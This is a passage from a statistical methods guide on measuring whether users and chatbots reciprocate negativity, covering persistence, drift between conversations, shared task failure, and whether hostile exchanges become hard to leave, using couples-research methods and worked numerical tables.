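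The rest is probably not due to chance. If couples within a group differed only by chance, the standard error of the difference between 2.5 and 1.4 would be about 0.3, and the difference would be highly significant. Real couples vary more than that, so the evidence is weaker, but it still suggests more reciprocity in the violent group.

The average z per couple is also a flawed measure, because each couple's z depends on how much they said and how often they were negative overall. Couples who argue rapidly and interrupt each other produce more codes per session, which raises their z just as doubling the counts does. Comparing the groups fairly would require a log odds ratio or Yule's Q for each couple, then a test across couples such as the shuffling test above. A chatbot study that compares 5,000 conversations with one model and 500 with another has the same problem on a larger scale, since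 the first model's pooled z would be about three times as high even if the two models behaved identically.

### When the assistant is almost never negative

Set A's assistant is negative in 6.5% of its turns, probably far more often than most current assistants are. When negativity is rarer, some cells of the table will hold few or no cases, and the formulas will start to fail.

A researcher can notice the problem early by calculating the count that chance would produce in the top-left cell, which is the number of negative user turns times the assistant's base rate. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* cites a minimum expected count of three, and preferably five. The study, which tested how four clients in 35 therapy sessions responded to what their therapists said, dropped four kinds of transition whose expected count was five or less. Set A's expected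 count of 6.5 is high enough. If the assistant were negative in one turn in a thousand, a researcher would need 5,000 negative user turns to expect five cases.

When a cell is empty, the odds ratio is zero, infinite or undefined. Yule's Q is then −1, +1 or undefined, as *Measuring binding effects in event-based episodic representations* notes in a discussion of memory tests. A common remedy is to add one half to every cell, a correction the MRC CBU pages also give for the odds ratio.

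This remedy works tolerably when the two rows are about the same size, but in chatbot data negative user turns are usually much rarer than others. Suppose a log has 300 negative user turns and 2,700 others:

| Negative replies to the 300 negative turns | Negative replies to the 2,700 others | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adding one half | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | Infinite | 64 | 3.3 to 1,200 |
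| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.07 to 25 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | 9.0 | 0.2 to 450 |

In the last row the assistant was never negative, yet the corrected odds ratio is nine. The correction adds half a case to both the 300 turns that follow negative user turns and the 2,700 that don't, which creates a higher rate in the smaller group. The middle row has the same problem. The assistant's only negative replies were to users who weren't negative, but the corrected odds ratio suggests slight reciprocity.

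A careful reader can see from the wide intervals that the estimates are uncertain, but not if a researcher corrects each conversation separately and averages the results. A conversation with two hostile user turns, eight calm ones and an assistant that is never negative gets a corrected odds ratio of 3.4. An average over thousands of conversations like this would show strong reciprocity with a narrow margin of error, but the correction would have produced all of the apparent reciprocity. A conversation in which the assistant is never negative contains no information about whether its negativity depends on the user's, so researchers should leave it out of an average of odds ratios but still count it towards the assistant's base rate.

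Adding amounts proportional to the row sizes is safer. Adding 0.1 to both cells in the row for the 300 negative turns and 0.9 to both cells in the other row gives the table with no negative replies an odds ratio of exactly 1.

An exact test doesn't require adding anything. It calculates the probability of every possible table with the same totals. In the first row, the assistant was negative three times in 3,000 turns, each time after a negative user turn. If the user's behaviour made no difference, each negative reply would have about a one-in-ten chance of following a negative user turn, so the probability that all three would is about one in a thousand. This is good evidence that the assistant reciprocates, but the interval from 3.3 to 1,200 leaves the strength of the effect very uncertain. Someone should also reread all three cases, because a single coding mistake would change the result.

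An assistant that was never negative after 300 hostile turns may still have a true rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 independent turns would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the data rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of turns gives approximately the same limit. Ruling out rates above 0.2% would therefore take about 1,500 hostile turns with no negative replies.

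A result of zero can therefore be consistent with strong reciprocity. If the same assistant is negative in 0.1% of its replies to calm users, it could be ten times as likely to be negative after an insult, and a test with 300 insults might well miss it.

The sample sizes in published tests are often smaller. In Guey and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 never flatly ended its participation in the 48 final replies to escalating abuse. Taken as 48 independent trials, this rules out rates above about 6%. But the 48 conversations came from eight scripts, each run three times in two languages. If a model's answer depends mostly on the script, there are closer to eight independent trials, and zero in eight rules out only rates above 31%. The study also included eight comparison conversations per model in which users were frustrated but not insulting. Guey and colleagues rightly present that comparison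 as descriptive, because eight conversations are too few to establish how often a model withdraws from users who don't insult it. Researchers would need more scripts to learn about abuse in general, because rerunning the same scripts only tightens the estimate for those scripts.

### Computing both directions

The measures so far cover how the assistant reacts to the user. Measuring the reverse requires a second table, built from the assistant-to-user transitions.

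Suppose that set A's 1,000 exchanges came from 200 conversations. Leaving out the last assistant turn of each gives 800 transitions:

| | User's next turn negative | User's next turn not negative | Total | Share negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant negative | 15 | 35 | 50 | 30% |
| Assistant not negative | 60 | 690 | 750 | 8% |

The difference is 22 percentage points and the odds ratio is 4.9, with an interval from about 2.6 to 9.5. Of the assistant's 65 negative turns, 15 came last in their conversations, so they don't appear in the table. If users left because of those turns, the table understates how badly users react.

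The first table can't be used to measure how users react to the assistant, even with its rows and columns swapped, because its user turns came before the assistant turns. In set A, users were negative just before 20 of the 65 negative assistant turns (31%) and just before 80 of the 935 others (9%). These percentages look very similar to those in the second table, and the odds ratio is still 4.75, because swapping rows and columns doesn't change it. Using the swapped table would therefore always make the two directions look equally strong, even if users ignored the assistant's tone completely.

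*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* calculated its index separately for each direction and found a difference. Every version of the chatbot showed more empathy after users disclosed something personal. Users reciprocated the chatbot's disclosures most clearly in the version with the matching persona, where 62% of their turns after a deep disclosure by the chatbot contained one of their own. The therapy study measured only one direction, from therapist to client, which suits a study of how therapists influence clients but couldn't have detected a cycle.

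The strength of the cycle is the product of the two differences, 0.15 × 0.22, or about 3.3 percentage points. Odds ratios can't be multiplied this way, which is a good reason to report the differences as well. The estimate may be too high, because some of the 22 points may be due to persistence.

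## Separating reciprocity from persistence, drift and differences between conversations

In the last example, users were negative after 30% of the assistant's negative turns and after 8% of its other turns. This gap can appear even if no user reacts to the assistant's tone. The log may mix calm conversations with hostile ones, or angry users may stay angry. Both parties may become more negative as conversations go on, or a task that keeps failing may irritate the user and make the assistant's replies defensive. Researchers can test for each of these explanations.

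### Mixing calm and hostile conversations

Suppose a log has 1,000 transitions from calm conversations and 100 from hostile ones. The user is negative in 50 turns in the calm conversations and 60 in the hostile ones. Whatever the user does, the assistant is negative 2% of the time in the calm conversations and 50% of the time in the hostile ones.

| | Assistant negative | Assistant not negative | Share negative |
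| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm, user negative | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Calm, user not negative | 19 | 931 | 2% |
| Hostile, user negative | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Hostile, user not negative | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Pooled, user negative | 31 | 79 | 28% |
| Pooled, user not negative | 39 | 951 | 4% |

The odds ratio is exactly 1 in both the calm and the hostile conversations, but in the pooled counts it is (31 × 951) / (79 × 39), or about 9.6. Most of the user's negative turns come from hostile conversations, where the assistant is often negative anyway, and nearly all the other turns come from calm ones. A negative user turn therefore predicts a negative reply in the pooled counts only because both are more common in hostile conversations.

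Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In *Multivariate Multinomial Logit Models for Dyadic Sequential Interaction Data*, de Rooij and Kroonenberg (2003) combined over 70,000 observations of 117 pairs of children and play therapists into one table, and warned that the combined pattern might therefore not match any particular child. They accepted this risk because they wanted to advise therapists about future children they would know nothing about in advance. That reason doesn't apply to a reciprocity study, which is about what happens within a conversation.

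Patterns within conversations can be the opposite of patterns between them. Zeng and colleagues found that an assistant's apology was followed by more hostility in the user's next turn, but that models which apologised more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models).

The simplest remedy is to compare turns only with other turns in the same conversation. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio does this by calculating *ad/N* and *bc/N* for each conversation, summing each across conversations, and dividing the first total by the second. If we treat the two groups above as two long conversations, both totals are 0.931 + 6, so the ratio is 1. A conversation in which the assistant is never negative adds zero to both totals, so we don't need to add 0.5 to its empty cells.

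A regression can do the same by giving each conversation its own baseline. A model with *fixed effects* makes no assumption about how the baselines vary and uses only differences within conversations. A model with *random effects* assumes that the baselines follow a bell curve and estimates its width. Random effects make better use of short conversations, but the usual version also assumes that the assistant's baseline is unrelated to how often the user is negative. That is false in the example, where the assistant's baseline is high when users are hostile. This does little harm in long conversations, which provide enough data to estimate each baseline well. With only two or three exchanges, some of the false reciprocity will remain unless the model also includes a measure of the user's overall hostility.

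Shuffling the assistant's codes within each conversation also protects against mixing, because each conversation keeps its own totals. But it breaks up runs of negative turns and removes any trend over time, so a result that passes this test could still come from persistence or drift.

### Persistence

Suppose an assistant is negative after 20% of negative user turns and 4% of other user turns. Suppose also that users ignore the assistant's tone, and are negative in 50% of the turns that follow a negative turn of their own and in 5% of the rest.

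| User's earlier turn | Assistant's reply | Cases | User's next turn negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Negative | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Negative | Not negative | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Not negative | Negative | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Not negative | Not negative | 960 | 48 (5%) |

In this table, only the assistant reciprocates. Its negative replies mostly go to users who are already angry, and those users stay angry. A researcher who ignores the first column will therefore find that users are negative after 12 of the assistant's 60 negative turns (20%) and 88 of its 1,040 other turns (8.5%). The odds ratio is about 2.7, which looks like a cycle, but splitting the table by the user's earlier turn removes the effect.

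This is why de Rooij and Kroonenberg recommend adding each party's dependence on its own past to a model before its dependence on the other party. In their play therapy data, a model in which nothing depended on the past would have needed 45% of the observations moved to other cells to fit perfectly. Adding each party's own past reduced this to 9.8%, and adding the other party's past as well reduced it only to 8.8%. Each party's own past mattered so much partly because observers coded the play every five seconds, so one activity could fill many intervals. Coding whole turns avoids that, but a user can still be angry for several turns.

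Software can also produce persistence. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models support people in crisis, found that filtering left some of Claude Fable 5's replies blank. The next assistant turn was also blank in 79 of 93 cases after a blank turn and in 33 of 2,433 cases otherwise, an odds ratio of about 410. The test software had copied each blank into the conversation history, which probably prolonged the runs of blanks. Copying can't have started most of them, because 143 of 176 began at the first assistant turn, when there was no earlier blank to copy. Some of the association may come from tasks that triggered the filter every time. Anyone who codes blank replies as cold refusals could mistake such a run for an assistant that stays hostile.

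### The logistic model and its coefficients

A logistic regression can estimate reciprocity and persistence together. For the assistant's turns, the model is:

ln(odds that the assistant is negative) = b₀ + b₁U + b₂A + b₃UA

*U* is 1 if the user's latest turn is negative and 0 otherwise, and *A* is the same for the assistant's own previous turn. Suppose the coefficients are −4, 1.5, 1 and 0.5:

| User's latest turn | Assistant's previous turn | Log odds | Chance of a negative reply |
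| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not negative | Not negative | −4 | 1.8% |
| Negative | Not negative | −4 + 1.5 = −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Not negative | Negative | −4 + 1 = −3 | 4.7% |
| Negative | Negative | −4 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = −1 | 27% |

The intercept, b₀, determines the chance of a negative reply when neither earlier turn was negative. The reciprocity coefficient, b₁, gives an odds ratio of e^1.5, or about 4.5, when the assistant wasn't already negative. The persistence coefficient, b₂, gives an odds ratio of about 2.7 when the user wasn't negative. The interaction, b₃, measures how reciprocity changes when the assistant was already negative. Here it raises the odds ratio for reciprocity to e^(1.5 + 0.5), or about 7.4.

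The user's turns need a separate equation, with the assistant's latest turn as the reciprocity term and the user's own previous turn as the persistence term. In the earlier example of users who ignore the assistant, the reciprocity coefficient in this equation would be 0 and the persistence coefficient would be 2.94, an odds ratio of 19.

Fuchs, Nussbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Dyadic Sequence Data*, applied this model to a friendlier exchange. They filmed 64 couples for eight minutes after the woman had taken a stressful test, and coded every ten seconds whether she expressed stress and whether he supported her. Women who expressed stress more often had partners who gave support more often, with a correlation of 0.86. That alone couldn't show who was responding to whom. Fitting both equations in one multilevel model gave these coefficients:

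| Behaviour | Own previous behaviour | Partner's previous behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman expresses stress | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| Man gives support | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Both partners responded to each other, but each depended more on their own previous behaviour. Fuchs and colleagues coded behaviour as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1, so absent and present differ by two units. A coefficient of 0.69 therefore means an odds ratio of about 4, not 2.

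The multilevel model also showed that when couples expressed stress and gave support more often overall, their behavior depended less on what had just happened. Fuchs and colleagues cite a simulation in which such models underestimated standard errors with fewer than 50 couples but estimated them accurately with 100. A chatbot log usually has far more than 100 conversations, but an experiment built from eight scripts falls far short.

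Short conversations can also make persistence look weaker than it is. Suppose a user is negative in two of four turns, in random order. After a negative turn, only one of the other three is negative, so the chance that the next is negative is one in three. After any other turn, it is two in three. Pooling thousands of such conversations would give an odds ratio of 0.25, as if being negative calmed users down. Fixed-effects estimates of persistence from short conversations have a similar bias. If persistence is underestimated, the estimate of reciprocity can include some of it.

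### Why long lags prove little

An association between distant turns can come entirely from links between neighbouring ones. In the example where users ignore the assistant, each user turn depends only on the user's previous turn, and a negative turn raises the chance that the next one is negative by 45 percentage points. It therefore raises the chance for the turn after that by 0.45², or about 20 points, and for the third by about 9 points.

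Reciprocity produces associations at longer lags in the same way. In set A, the product of the two reciprocity effects was 3.3 points, so the user's two turns would be associated by that amount even without persistence. The 1993 study of violent couples calculated z scores at nine lags, but a single link at lag 1 could make all nine significant.

Researchers can test for a longer memory by adding earlier turns to the logistic model and checking whether its predictions improve. This is plausible for a chatbot because the language model usually receives the whole conversation each time it writes a reply. If an insult from three exchanges ago still helps predict the assistant's reply after the logistic model accounts for the latest turns, the assistant is reacting to more than the last message.

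### Drift over the conversation

Conversations can become more or less negative over time, which makes the data *non-stationary*. Suppose 500 transitions come from early in a set of conversations, when users are negative 10% of the time and assistants 2%, and another 500 come from late in the same conversations, when the rates are 40% and 20%. If neither party reacts to the other, the odds ratio is 1 in each half, but pooling the halves gives about 1.9. Giving each conversation its own baseline doesn't fix this, because the change happens within the conversation.

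Drift also differs between behaviours and between models. In the debates between models in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Claude Haiku's rate of offering counter-evidence fell from 0.189 in early turns to 0.003 in late ones, while its rate of concession hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's rate of concession fell from 0.189 to 0.044. A correction for drift based on one model therefore won't suit another.

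Drift may have affected the couples in Fuchs and colleagues' study too. At first, almost every woman expressed stress and almost every man supported her. After about 100 seconds, a growing share of couples did neither. The model had no term for time, so part of what looks like partners responding to each other could be both of them calming down over time.

In a 1979 study of group discussions, Ellis found that the transition probabilities changed over time and tried to correct for this drift by combining them into a single "composite matrix". *Nonstationary Data Should Not Be "Corrected"* (1982) objected that the matrix didn't contain the probabilities of moving from one act to the next, and that nobody could legitimately interpret it. It also argued that correction was the wrong response to finding drift. This last objection is the most important for chatbots, because if an assistant ignores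 insults for ten turns and then starts returning them, that change is the main finding. A single average wouldn't describe the assistant's behavior in either period.

One alternative is to split conversations into phases and estimate reciprocity in each. *Change over time in interactions between unfamiliar toddlers* used early, middle and late phases in a multilevel model. The number of contingency sequences, in which the toddlers' actions depended on each other's, fell between the early and middle phases and then levelled off, which a straight line would have missed. Each phase needs plenty of data, so a chat with only three exchanges is too short to split into three phases.

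The other option is to add turn number to the logistic model. A term for turn number allows negativity to rise or fall over the conversation, and multiplying turn number by the reciprocity term tests whether the parties react more strongly as the conversation continues. It often makes sense to use the logarithm of turn number, because behavior probably changes more between turns 2 and 4 than between turns 32 and 34.

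Drift can also appear when no individual conversation changes, because conversations vary in length. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected people's chats with language models and their own reports of whether they had succeeded. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user turns and successful ones 3.12. Based on the paper's failure rates, about 23% of conversations failed, but these contained about 37% of the user turns. Late turns therefore come disproportionately from conversations that are going badly. Conversation baselines deal with this, as does following a fixed group of conversations that all reach a given length.

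A permutation test can also account for drift if researchers swap whole sequences of assistant codes between conversations of the same length, which preserves runs of negativity and the trend over time. They should swap only between conversations with similar base rates, or a mix of calm and hostile conversations will look like reciprocity.

### When the task keeps failing

A failing task can make both parties negative at once. A user whose code has crashed for the fourth time is likely to be rude, and the assistant, with no fix to offer, may blame the user's setup. If the code had worked, both might have been pleasant. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* found that users' experience in real coding chats rarely recovered from early failures, so a failing task can last long enough to look like a reciprocity cycle.

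The assistant's tone can also worsen without any hostility from the user. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave language models unsolvable puzzles and rejected each answer with the same neutral message. Over eight turns, the average frustration in the replies of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. More than 70% of its conversations contained strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Much of what Gemma wrote was self-reproach, which the coding scheme described earlier wouldn't count as hostile. But if real users had sworn in the later turns, researchers could easily have mistaken the swearing for the cause of the model's frustration.

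The most direct test is to code whether the assistant's last answer worked, add that to the statistical model, and compare how the assistant responds to hostile and civil complaints about failed answers. If it is just as negative after both, the failure explains its tone better than the hostility does. Soligo and colleagues built a similar comparison into their experiments by using neutral, aggressive, disappointed and sarcastic tones to reject answers to impossible puzzles.

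Annotators have to judge whether a task was failing from what happened before the turn under study. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found some breakdown or misunderstanding in 49.7% of about 250,000 conversations and sorted these by cause, such as a vague request or a hallucination. Labels like these could help identify failing tasks, but a label for a whole conversation may reflect what happened after an insult, including the assistant's reply. If an insult makes the assistant write worse code as well as ruder text, controlling for the bad code would hide part of its reaction to the insult.

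Fuchs and colleagues describe another test, for cases where nobody has measured the shared cause. A *hidden Markov model* assumes that the pair moves between unseen states, such as "stressed" and "coping", and that the state determines how both partners behave. Fuchs and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary one, in which behaviour depends directly on previous behaviour, using a score that falls with better fit and rises with complexity (lower is better). The ordinary model scored 5,138 and the hidden one 5,742, which counts against a shared state. However, couples in the hidden model they present couldn't return to the stressed state, and a more flexible model might have scored better. Most chats are also too short for this method, which needs long sequences.

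### A current example from teenage couples

Mitnick and colleagues used a multilevel log-linear model to study whether patterns in arguments were related to dating violence. A log-linear model predicts the logarithm of the count in each cell of a transition table. It gives the same information about reciprocity as the logistic model but doesn't treat one turn as the outcome.

They wanted to test coercion theory, which holds that people learn to be hostile because it works. If one partner becomes hostile and the other backs down, the hostile partner is more likely to try it again. This is *negative reinforcement*, in which the reward is that something unpleasant stops. The theory predicts that the other partner will back down, rather than become hostile too, as reciprocity predicts.

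The 209 couples came from in and around New York City. The partners were 14 to 18 years old. Each couple had been together for at least three months, and at least one partner reported a recent conflict. During about an hour of filmed tasks, they discussed their disagreements, built a Lego model with a time limit, and guided each other through puzzles. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses coded each five-second interval with the couples manual described earlier. A trainer also coded a random quarter of the interactions, and kappa was 0.54.

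For each partner, Mitnick and colleagues then marked every change from one interval to the next. A change from non-hostile to hostile was an escalation, and the reverse was a de-escalation. They counted four combinations:

| | Partner de-escalates next | Partner doesn't de-escalate next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One partner escalates | *a* | *b* |
| One partner doesn't escalate | *c* | *d* |

A similar table for reciprocity counted how often one partner's hostility followed the other's. The model gave each partner a score for each tendency and allowed the scores to vary between couples. It used data from the 183 couples who had at least one conflict in the problem-solving discussions. Mitnick and colleagues then correlated these scores with psychological and physical aggression, using whichever was higher, the teenager's own report or their partner's report about them.

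| | Psychological aggression | Physical aggression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner backs down after one's own escalation | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Negative reciprocity | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Ratio of hostile to non-hostile behaviour | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The correlations for backing down and for the ratio were statistically significant but small, while those for reciprocity were not significant. Each measure explained between 1.3% and 2.5% of the variation in aggression, and none of those percentages differed significantly from zero.

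The result for reciprocity is weaker evidence than it looks. Reciprocity scores varied much less between partners than reinforcement scores did (variances of 0.007 and 0.064), which left less variation that could correlate with aggression. Coding errors would weaken the correlations further. The paper is also unclear about what it measured, since its table counts hostility that follows hostility, but its description of the model refers to escalation that follows escalation. Earlier studies had mixed results. One by Capaldi and colleagues, with slightly older couples, linked the reciprocation of low-level physical aggression to violence, while a 2019 study of adolescents found no link between negative reciprocity and violence.

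The support for coercion theory also has a weakness. Only a partner who is already hostile can de-escalate, but the "doesn't de-escalate" column also includes partners who were calm throughout. Couples who are hostile more often therefore have more chances to de-escalate, and the ratio of hostile behaviour was itself related to aggression. The reported correlations don't separate de-escalation from the overall level of hostility. Including the partner's state just before the escalation would have helped, for the same reason that a reciprocity model needs a persistence term.

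A chatbot study can use the multilevel approach but probably not the tables. Two ten-minute discussions contain 240 five-second intervals, enough for most couples to have some counts in most cells. A chat with four exchanges would leave most cells empty, so modeling individual turns is better.

### A recommended model for chatbot data

A sensible starting point is a multilevel logistic regression with one equation for the assistant's turns and another for the user's. These are the terms in the assistant's equation, which starts at the second exchange:

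| Term | What it accounts for |
| --- | --- |
| User's latest turn | Reciprocity |
| Assistant's previous turn | Persistence |
| A random baseline for each conversation | Differences between conversations |
| Codes of the two opening turns | A hostile start that goes with a high baseline |
| Logarithm of the exchange number | Drift |
| Whether the assistant's last answer failed | A shared cause |

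The equation for the user's turns swaps the two roles. The opening turns indicate a conversation's general hostility better than an average over all its turns, because later user turns may be reactions to the assistant. But in the second exchange, the assistant's previous turn is also its opening turn, so separating persistence from a hostile start requires many conversations with at least three exchanges.

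Researchers with enough negative turns can add interactions of reciprocity with persistence and with exchange number, and let the reciprocity effect vary between conversations. With 30 negative assistant turns in the dataset, even the basic model is too large, and researchers would do better to report a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio and say that the data can't rule out persistence. If several conversations come from one user or one script, the model also needs a baseline for each user or script. To compare two chatbots, researchers should put both in one model and test whether the reciprocity coefficient differs between them.

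At a minimum, a paper should report the number of conversations, exchanges and negative turns for each party, and the raw transition table in each direction. It should also give every coefficient with its interval, the variation between conversations, and the reciprocity estimate after each term is added to the model. If an odds ratio falls from 9 to 1.2 once conversations have their own baselines, the original association came mostly from differences between conversations.

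Odds ratios can also change when researchers add a term that isn't a source of bias, so they should convert each estimate into percentage points. They can use the fitted model to predict the chance of a negative reply for every exchange, once with the user's latest turn set to negative and once with it set to non-negative, and then average the differences. Multiplying the averages for the two directions gives a rough estimate of the cycle's strength that accounts for persistence.

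The last check is to run the whole analysis on simulated conversations that match the real data's conversation lengths, base rates, persistence and drift, but have a reciprocity coefficient of zero. If the researcher simulates 1,000 datasets and uses the usual 5% threshold, about 50 should give a significant result by chance. If 300 do, something other than reciprocity is still producing significant results.

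## Testing whether negativity is hard to leave

Two users may react equally strongly to a rude reply, but one is polite again in the next message while the other argues for ten more. Couples researchers often describe negativity as an "absorbing state" that distressed couples get stuck in. The term has two meanings, and only the looser one could apply to most arguments.

### What "absorbing" means

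The strict meaning of "absorbing" comes from *Markov chains*. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. A state is absorbing if the chance of leaving it is zero, like the finish square in a board game.

The looser meaning comes from John Gottman. In Psychotherapy Networker's *Why Marriages Fail* (1994), he described marriages that had gone wrong over years, in which no subject was free of "the all-absorbing state of their mutual contempt and defensiveness". In Psychotherapy Networker's *The Science of Togetherness* (2017), he and Julie Gottman applied the idea to single conversations, calling it the "Negative Markov Absorbing State". They wrote that unhappy couples slip from neutral or positive feelings into negative ones, which are "easy to enter but hard to exit".

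Based on how 130 newlywed couples argued, the Gottmans say that unhappy couples get stuck in negativity because their attempts at repair fail, though they don't mean that these couples never calm down. This explanation is partly circular if coders call a repair successful whenever the negativity stops. Judging an apology by the user's next turn is the same mistake.

In 1993 Gottman distinguished entering negativity from staying in it. *Start-up* is a move from neutral to negative, and *continuance* is a move from negative to negative. He studied 73 couples at two points four years apart and sorted them into three stable types and two unstable ones. The stable and unstable couples differed in how often they seriously considered divorce and how often they divorced. The predictive value of such measures is uncertain. When other researchers followed 85 young couples from at-risk backgrounds for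 about two and a half years, neither women's negative start-up nor men's failure to calm a partner's negativity predicted the status of the relationship.

The distinction is still useful for chatbots because the remedies differ. An assistant with high start-up provokes arguments, while one with high continuance prolongs arguments that may have begun for other reasons.

### Four states of an exchange

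To measure entry and exit, a researcher can give each exchange one of four states: neither party is negative, only the user is, only the assistant is, or both are. Suppose a log contains 2,000 transitions from one exchange to the next:

| Current exchange | Next: neither | Next: user only | Next: assistant only | Next: both | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1,710 | 54 | 27 | 9 | 1,800 |
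| User only | 60 | 42 | 6 | 12 | 120 |
| Assistant only | 28 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Both | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 40 |

The *entry probability* is the chance that some negativity follows a calm exchange. Here it is (54 + 27 + 9) / 1,800, or 5%. The *exit probability* is the chance that a calm exchange follows a negative one, which is (60 + 28 + 8) / 200, or 48%.

That 48% combines exchanges with very different outcomes. Calm followed half of the exchanges in which only the user was negative, but only 20% of those in which both parties were. Another 40% of the mutually negative exchanges were followed by one in which only one party was negative. A researcher could therefore report that pairs leave mutual hostility 60% or 20% of the time, depending on whether one-sided hostility counts as leaving. Requiring a return to calm is closer to what the Gottmans describe.

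Long runs don't prove that the parties are keeping each other negative. In a run of "user only" exchanges, for example, the assistant hasn't reciprocated. A study of run lengths therefore still needs the controls for persistence.

### Equal base rates, different runs

Two simplified chains, in which each exchange is either negative or calm, show why we can't tell from the base rate whether negativity is hard to leave.

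| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of entering negativity | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance of staying negative | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of leaving | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Share of exchanges that are negative | 20% | 20% |
| Average length of a negative run | 5 exchanges | 1.25 exchanges |
| Negative runs per 1,000 exchanges | 40 | 160 |
| Runs that last at least five exchanges | 41% | 0.2% |

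In the long run, a chain enters negativity as often as it leaves, so the share of negative exchanges is the entry probability divided by the sum of the entry and exit probabilities. This is 0.05 / 0.25 for chain 1 and 0.20 / 1.00 for chain 2, or 20% for both. The average length of a negative run, in exchanges, is one divided by the exit probability. In chain 2, the chance of negativity is 20% regardless of what came before, so its occasional negative runs occur by chance.

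Chain 1 is the one that gets stuck, but it doesn't fit a literal reading of "easier to enter than to leave", because its entry probability is 5% and its exit probability is 20%. Entry can be more likely than exit only if the pair is negative more than half the time, so the literal test measures the base rate again. The same problem may affect the Gottmans' evidence. They report that stable, happy couples express about five positive emotions for each negative one during conflict, while couples close to divorce express one or fewer. If every moment were either positive or negative, a ratio below one would mean exactly that entry was more likely than exit, and the ratio and the absorbing state would be the same finding. (Neutral moments complicate this.)

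A better test is to compare the chance of staying negative with the chance of becoming negative. Those chances are 80% and 5% in chain 1, and 20% and 20% in chain 2.

Negativity that is hard to leave can also look like escalation. If a conversation follows chain 1 and opens calmly, the chance that an exchange is negative is 5% at the second exchange, 9% at the third and 14% at the fifth, and it keeps rising towards its long-run average of 20%. The chance rises only because the conversation opened calmly. The entry and exit probabilities stay the same throughout.

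### What a finite log can show

Researchers cannot prove from a log that an exit probability is exactly zero. Suppose they find 60 mutually negative exchanges that were each followed by another exchange, and the pair never calmed down in the next one. Dividing three by 60, as for an assistant that was never negative, shows that the exit probability could still be as high as about 5%. At that probability, the average run would last 20 exchanges, which is very long, but the pair would eventually leave it.

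If all 60 opportunities came from three conversations, the result would mostly reflect three pairs that stayed negative. If each came from a different conversation, the result would show that pairs rarely calm down straight away, but not what happens later.

Picking negative exchanges at random and then reading backwards and forwards to find the whole run can exaggerate run lengths. A run of ten exchanges is ten times as likely to be picked as a run of one. In chain 1, runs found this way would average nine exchanges, though the true average is five. Sampling should instead start from the first exchange of each run.

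### When the conversation ends first

Many runs have no recorded ending because the conversation stops while it is still negative. Suppose a researcher follows 200 negative runs from their first exchange:

| Negative exchanges so far | Runs | Next exchange calm | Next exchange negative | User left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

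There are at least three ways to calculate how many runs ended in calm within this period:

| Treatment of users who left | Share that returned to calm |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as calm | 94% |
| Assume they would have calmed down as often as those who stayed | 83% |
| Count leaving as a separate outcome | 56% |

The 83% comes from *survival analysis*, a set of methods that medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study before it ends. At each step, the calculation uses only runs that had a next exchange. The chance of staying negative was 80 in 160 at the first step, 32 in 56 at the second and 12 in 20 at the third. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of still being negative after all three, so 83% would have calmed down. This *Kaplan–Meier* estimate is reasonable if the conversations ended for reasons unrelated to the argument, for example because a researcher's software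 stopped them all at a fixed time.

Users who leave during an argument are a different case, because the argument may be why they left. Statisticians call leaving a *competing event*, since it prevents a return to calm in that conversation. Both parties were seen to calm down in 56% of runs. The user left in another 38%, and the pair was still negative in the remaining 6%. The true figure for calming down would be 94% if all the users who left were about to calm down and 56% if none were, so reporting that range is more honest than choosing a figure inside it.

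Users leaving the conversation can also hide differences between assistants. Suppose two assistants have the same probability of exit from negativity among users who stay: half of those who continue after a negative exchange calm down in the next one. If 10% of the first assistant's users leave after each negative exchange and 40% of the second's do, 82% of the first assistant's arguments eventually end in calm, compared with 43% of the second's.

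A regression can model both events at once. Each negative exchange becomes one row of data, with the outcome recorded as calm, still negative, or ended. A *multinomial* logistic regression, which allows more than two outcomes, estimates how each predictor changes the chance of each outcome. Useful predictors include whether the assistant fixed the problem and how long the user took to reply, since a break can calm people by itself. The Gottman Institute describes an experiment in which couples interrupted an argument to read magazines for 20 minutes. Their discussion changed greatly after the break, and the partners regained their humour and affection.

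If the assistant can end a conversation, the analysis should count those endings as a fourth outcome, separate from users leaving. Otherwise, an assistant that closes abusive chats will look like one that drives people away.

### Does a long run get harder to leave?

In a simple Markov chain, the exit probability is the same after ten negative exchanges as after one. If negativity becomes harder to leave over time, the exit probability should fall as the run continues.

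In the table of 200 runs, the chance of returning to calm appears to fall as negativity continues. Among runs that had a next exchange, calm followed 50% of the time after one negative exchange, 43% after two and 40% after three. But the evidence is weak. The combined rate for the last two rows is 42%, eight percentage points below the first, and the standard error of that difference is about seven points.

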